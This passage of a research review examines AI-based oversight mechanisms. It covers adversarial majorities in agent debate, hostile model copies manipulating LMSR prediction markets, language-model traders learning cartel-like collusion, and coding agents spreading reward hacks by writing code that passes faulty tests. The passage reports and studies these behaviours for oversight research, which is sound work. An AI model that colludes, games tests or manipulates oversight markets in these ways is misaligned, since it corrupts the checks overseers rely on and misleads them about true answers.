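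A hostile majority can outvote honest agents in a debate without convincing them. *MADBench* (2026) tested debates in which three of five agents pushed the same wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 28.3% of debates, even though honest agents who had started out right changed their minds at most 3.3% of the time. Debate's collapse may likewise have less to do with persuasion than Begin and colleagues suggest. They attribute it to misleading arguments that spread faster than anyone could correct them.

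### Why the market's extra protection is an illusion

Begin and colleagues also tested a rule under which a hostile copy skips its bet whenever the price of the true answer is above 0.65. With two honest copies out of ten, the rule raised accuracy from 55.2% to 77.2%, and with one, from 58.4% to 75.2%. The hostile copies skipped about 45% of their bets. Begin and colleagues describe this as self-deterrence, since the LMSR makes it expensive to reverse a price that strongly favors one answer.

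With *b* = 100, a trader who pushes the price of the true answer down from 0.65 to 0.35 loses 61.9 when the answer proves true. Pushing it down from 0.95 to 0.35 loses 99.9, almost all of a copy's starting money. A trader who wants to keep that money has good reason not to make such a trade.

But this cost did not affect any copy's decisions, because the models received the same instructions as before and the program cancelled their bets for them. The accuracy figures without the rule, 55.2% and 58.4%, show the effect of hostile traders that ignore their losses. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer approved would probably also accept the losses as the price of the attack, and could keep trading indefinitely if supplied with money from outside the market.

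The rule also used the answer key, because it depended on the price of the *true* answer. This probably explains how a market full of hostile traders could beat one with ten honest traders. When the honest copies were right, the price of the true answer rose and the rule kept the hostile copies out. When the honest copies were wrong, the price stayed low and the hostile copies could bet. On those questions the hostile copies often shared the honest copies' mistake, so by betting against the answer they believed was correct, they moved the price towards the truth, which real attackers would not do.

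Another reason Begin and colleagues call the improvement an upper bound is that the copies nearly always reported 90 to 100% confidence. The honest ones therefore bet heavily and moved the price far enough to trigger the rule. More cautious honest traders would have triggered it less often.

Hanson argued in 2009 that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because their losses are profits for anyone who knows better, which attracts informed traders. This requires informed traders with enough money to oppose the manipulator, and an outcome that eventually pays them. The argument therefore doesn't apply when the traders are copies of a model that share a misconception, since none of them knows better, or when no outcome ever settles the bets.

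### Whether trained traders learn to collude

Traders could also damage a market by cooperating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simple reinforcement-learning programs could keep their trading profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to anything. Tran and Yu (2026) asked in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* whether language models trained in the same way really collude.

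High profits alone don't show that traders are colluding. In a cartel, each member could earn more for a while by breaking the agreement, but fear of punishment deters them. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions. If the rival doesn't react, it isn't enforcing collusion.

In the trading market, two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Large orders push the price towards the true value, which reduces the traders' profits. If both trade about a quarter less than they would in competition, they each earn one eighth more, and the price reflects less of what they know.

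A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, seemed to learn to collude after training against copies of itself, earning profits 1.15 times the competitive level. But when one trader deviated from this apparent collusion, its rival did not react, and the model placed the same orders when it had no rival. It had learned to order the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. In that market, the resulting orders happened to resemble a cartel's, but in a market with half as much random trading, the same rule led to trading far more aggressive than the competitive level. A version with 1.7 billion parameters ended up trading at about the competitive level.

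The models came closer to collusion in a second game, where two firms set prices for similar products. When the small Qwen model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup and did not respond to its rival's prices. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high, but two copies of this model did not punish each other for cutting prices. When it trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, it learned to match price cuts. Two copies of that model kept prices high, earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and matched any cut. In four of nine training runs, this matching made a 10% cut unprofitable, so the copies enforced a cartel without having been trained to form one.

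The enforcement was weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A price war would have stopped the undercutting and earned more, but none of the language models discovered that strategy on its own. They hardly ever tried it, and training can only reinforce what a model tries. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars during training, models learned to wage them, mostly in the situations where the researchers had forced them. Larger models with longer training might explore more.

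Models that had received no such training rarely punished others. Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, did so, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other agents wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one. A supervisor who reads traders' notes could therefore suspect collusion where there is none, so the test with a copied market would be more reliable. Developers are well placed to run it because they can copy their own models.

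These results apply only partly to oversight markets. In an LMSR market with an observed outcome, traders as a group earn the most by moving the price all the way to the truth, so they have no joint reason to hold back as the asset traders did. A self-resolving market is more vulnerable to collusion, because traders can stay in an uninformative equilibrium without having to punish anyone who deviates. If the market opens at 0.50 with *b* = 100 and every trader always reports 0.99, the scored traders together gain 63.7 whatever the truth is. Traders could sustain this with a fixed habit that ignores everyone else, which is what training against copies produced in both of Tran and Yu's games.

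Nobody has trained language models in a self-resolving market to see whether they learn to collude. The equilibrium results for peer prediction in Qiu and colleagues do not rule this out in practice, because an equilibrium only guarantees that no participant gains by deviating alone, and training a model changes every copy that shares its weights at the same time.

### The payment rule as a training reward

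If traders learn from their profits, the market's payment rule is their reward function. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that researchers should stop treating markets as fixed settings for testing traders. They propose designing the payments, liquidity supply, settlement and trading rule together, and judging the result by how well the whole market works.

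Their simulation used LMSR markets on up to 60 claims about whether a dataset would be released by a certain day. A sponsor divided a fixed budget among a monitor who looked for evidence, the market maker's subsidy and reviewers who settled the claims. Some traders were agents that followed the news, and others were slow and had only private information. The market's score was the improvement in its forecasts, minus a penalty of 0.5 for each claim the reviewers settled wrongly.

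When each part of the market pursued its own goal, the average score was 2.62. Designing the parts together raised it to 4.69, and the joint design scored higher in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. Nearly all of the gain came from a new trading rule, which collected everyone's orders and filled them at a single price instead of letting fast agents trade first. The new rule made no difference when there were no slow traders, so it may not help much in a market made up only of AI models.

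The result most relevant to oversight is that wrong settlements rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world when a monitor was paid for every report instead of only for new evidence. The monitor paid for every report filled the record with repeats of old news, which used up the reviewers' time. Chen and colleagues admit that this follows largely from how they built the simulation. It is still a useful warning that the sponsor of an evidence market has to define what counts as new evidence before traders start submitting paraphrases.

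Other predictions failed. Chen and colleagues had expected designing the monitoring and the review together to help more as evidence became more useful for settling claims, but it helped less. They had also assumed that weaker agents would count repeated reports as fresh evidence. When two Claude models read simulated news in six of the worlds, the repeats hardly affected the accuracy of either model's forecasts. The new trading rule still raised the score with these models, but it no longer protected the slow traders.

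The simulation mostly does not test the argument in the title. The Claude models made their forecasts once, and the researchers reused those forecasts under every design, so no language model learned from the payments. The researchers also did not compare the market with averaging the forecasts, the obvious simpler alternative.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Traders in a market see what others have done and what paid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this kind of visibility affects teams of coding agents. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents but involved no trading or training, so they are only suggestive about markets.

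Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty and would fail correct code. Agents were instructed to report such problems and not to write code aimed at particular tests. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% once they could see that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and susceptibility varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test every time.

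Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and can learn a method even from a rejected one. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

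A market that published traders' arguments or evidence could spread tricks in the same way. If one trader found a style of argument that fooled the judge, every other trader would see it succeed and, unlike Vaid's agents, would have a financial reason to copy it. A trader could also profit by exposing the trick, if the market paid for corrections and the judge understood them.

The timing of such a correction may matter a lot. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of the agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. In the evidence market of Hossain and colleagues, traders can challenge a piece of evidence only after the judge has ruled on it, and by then others may have started to imitate it.
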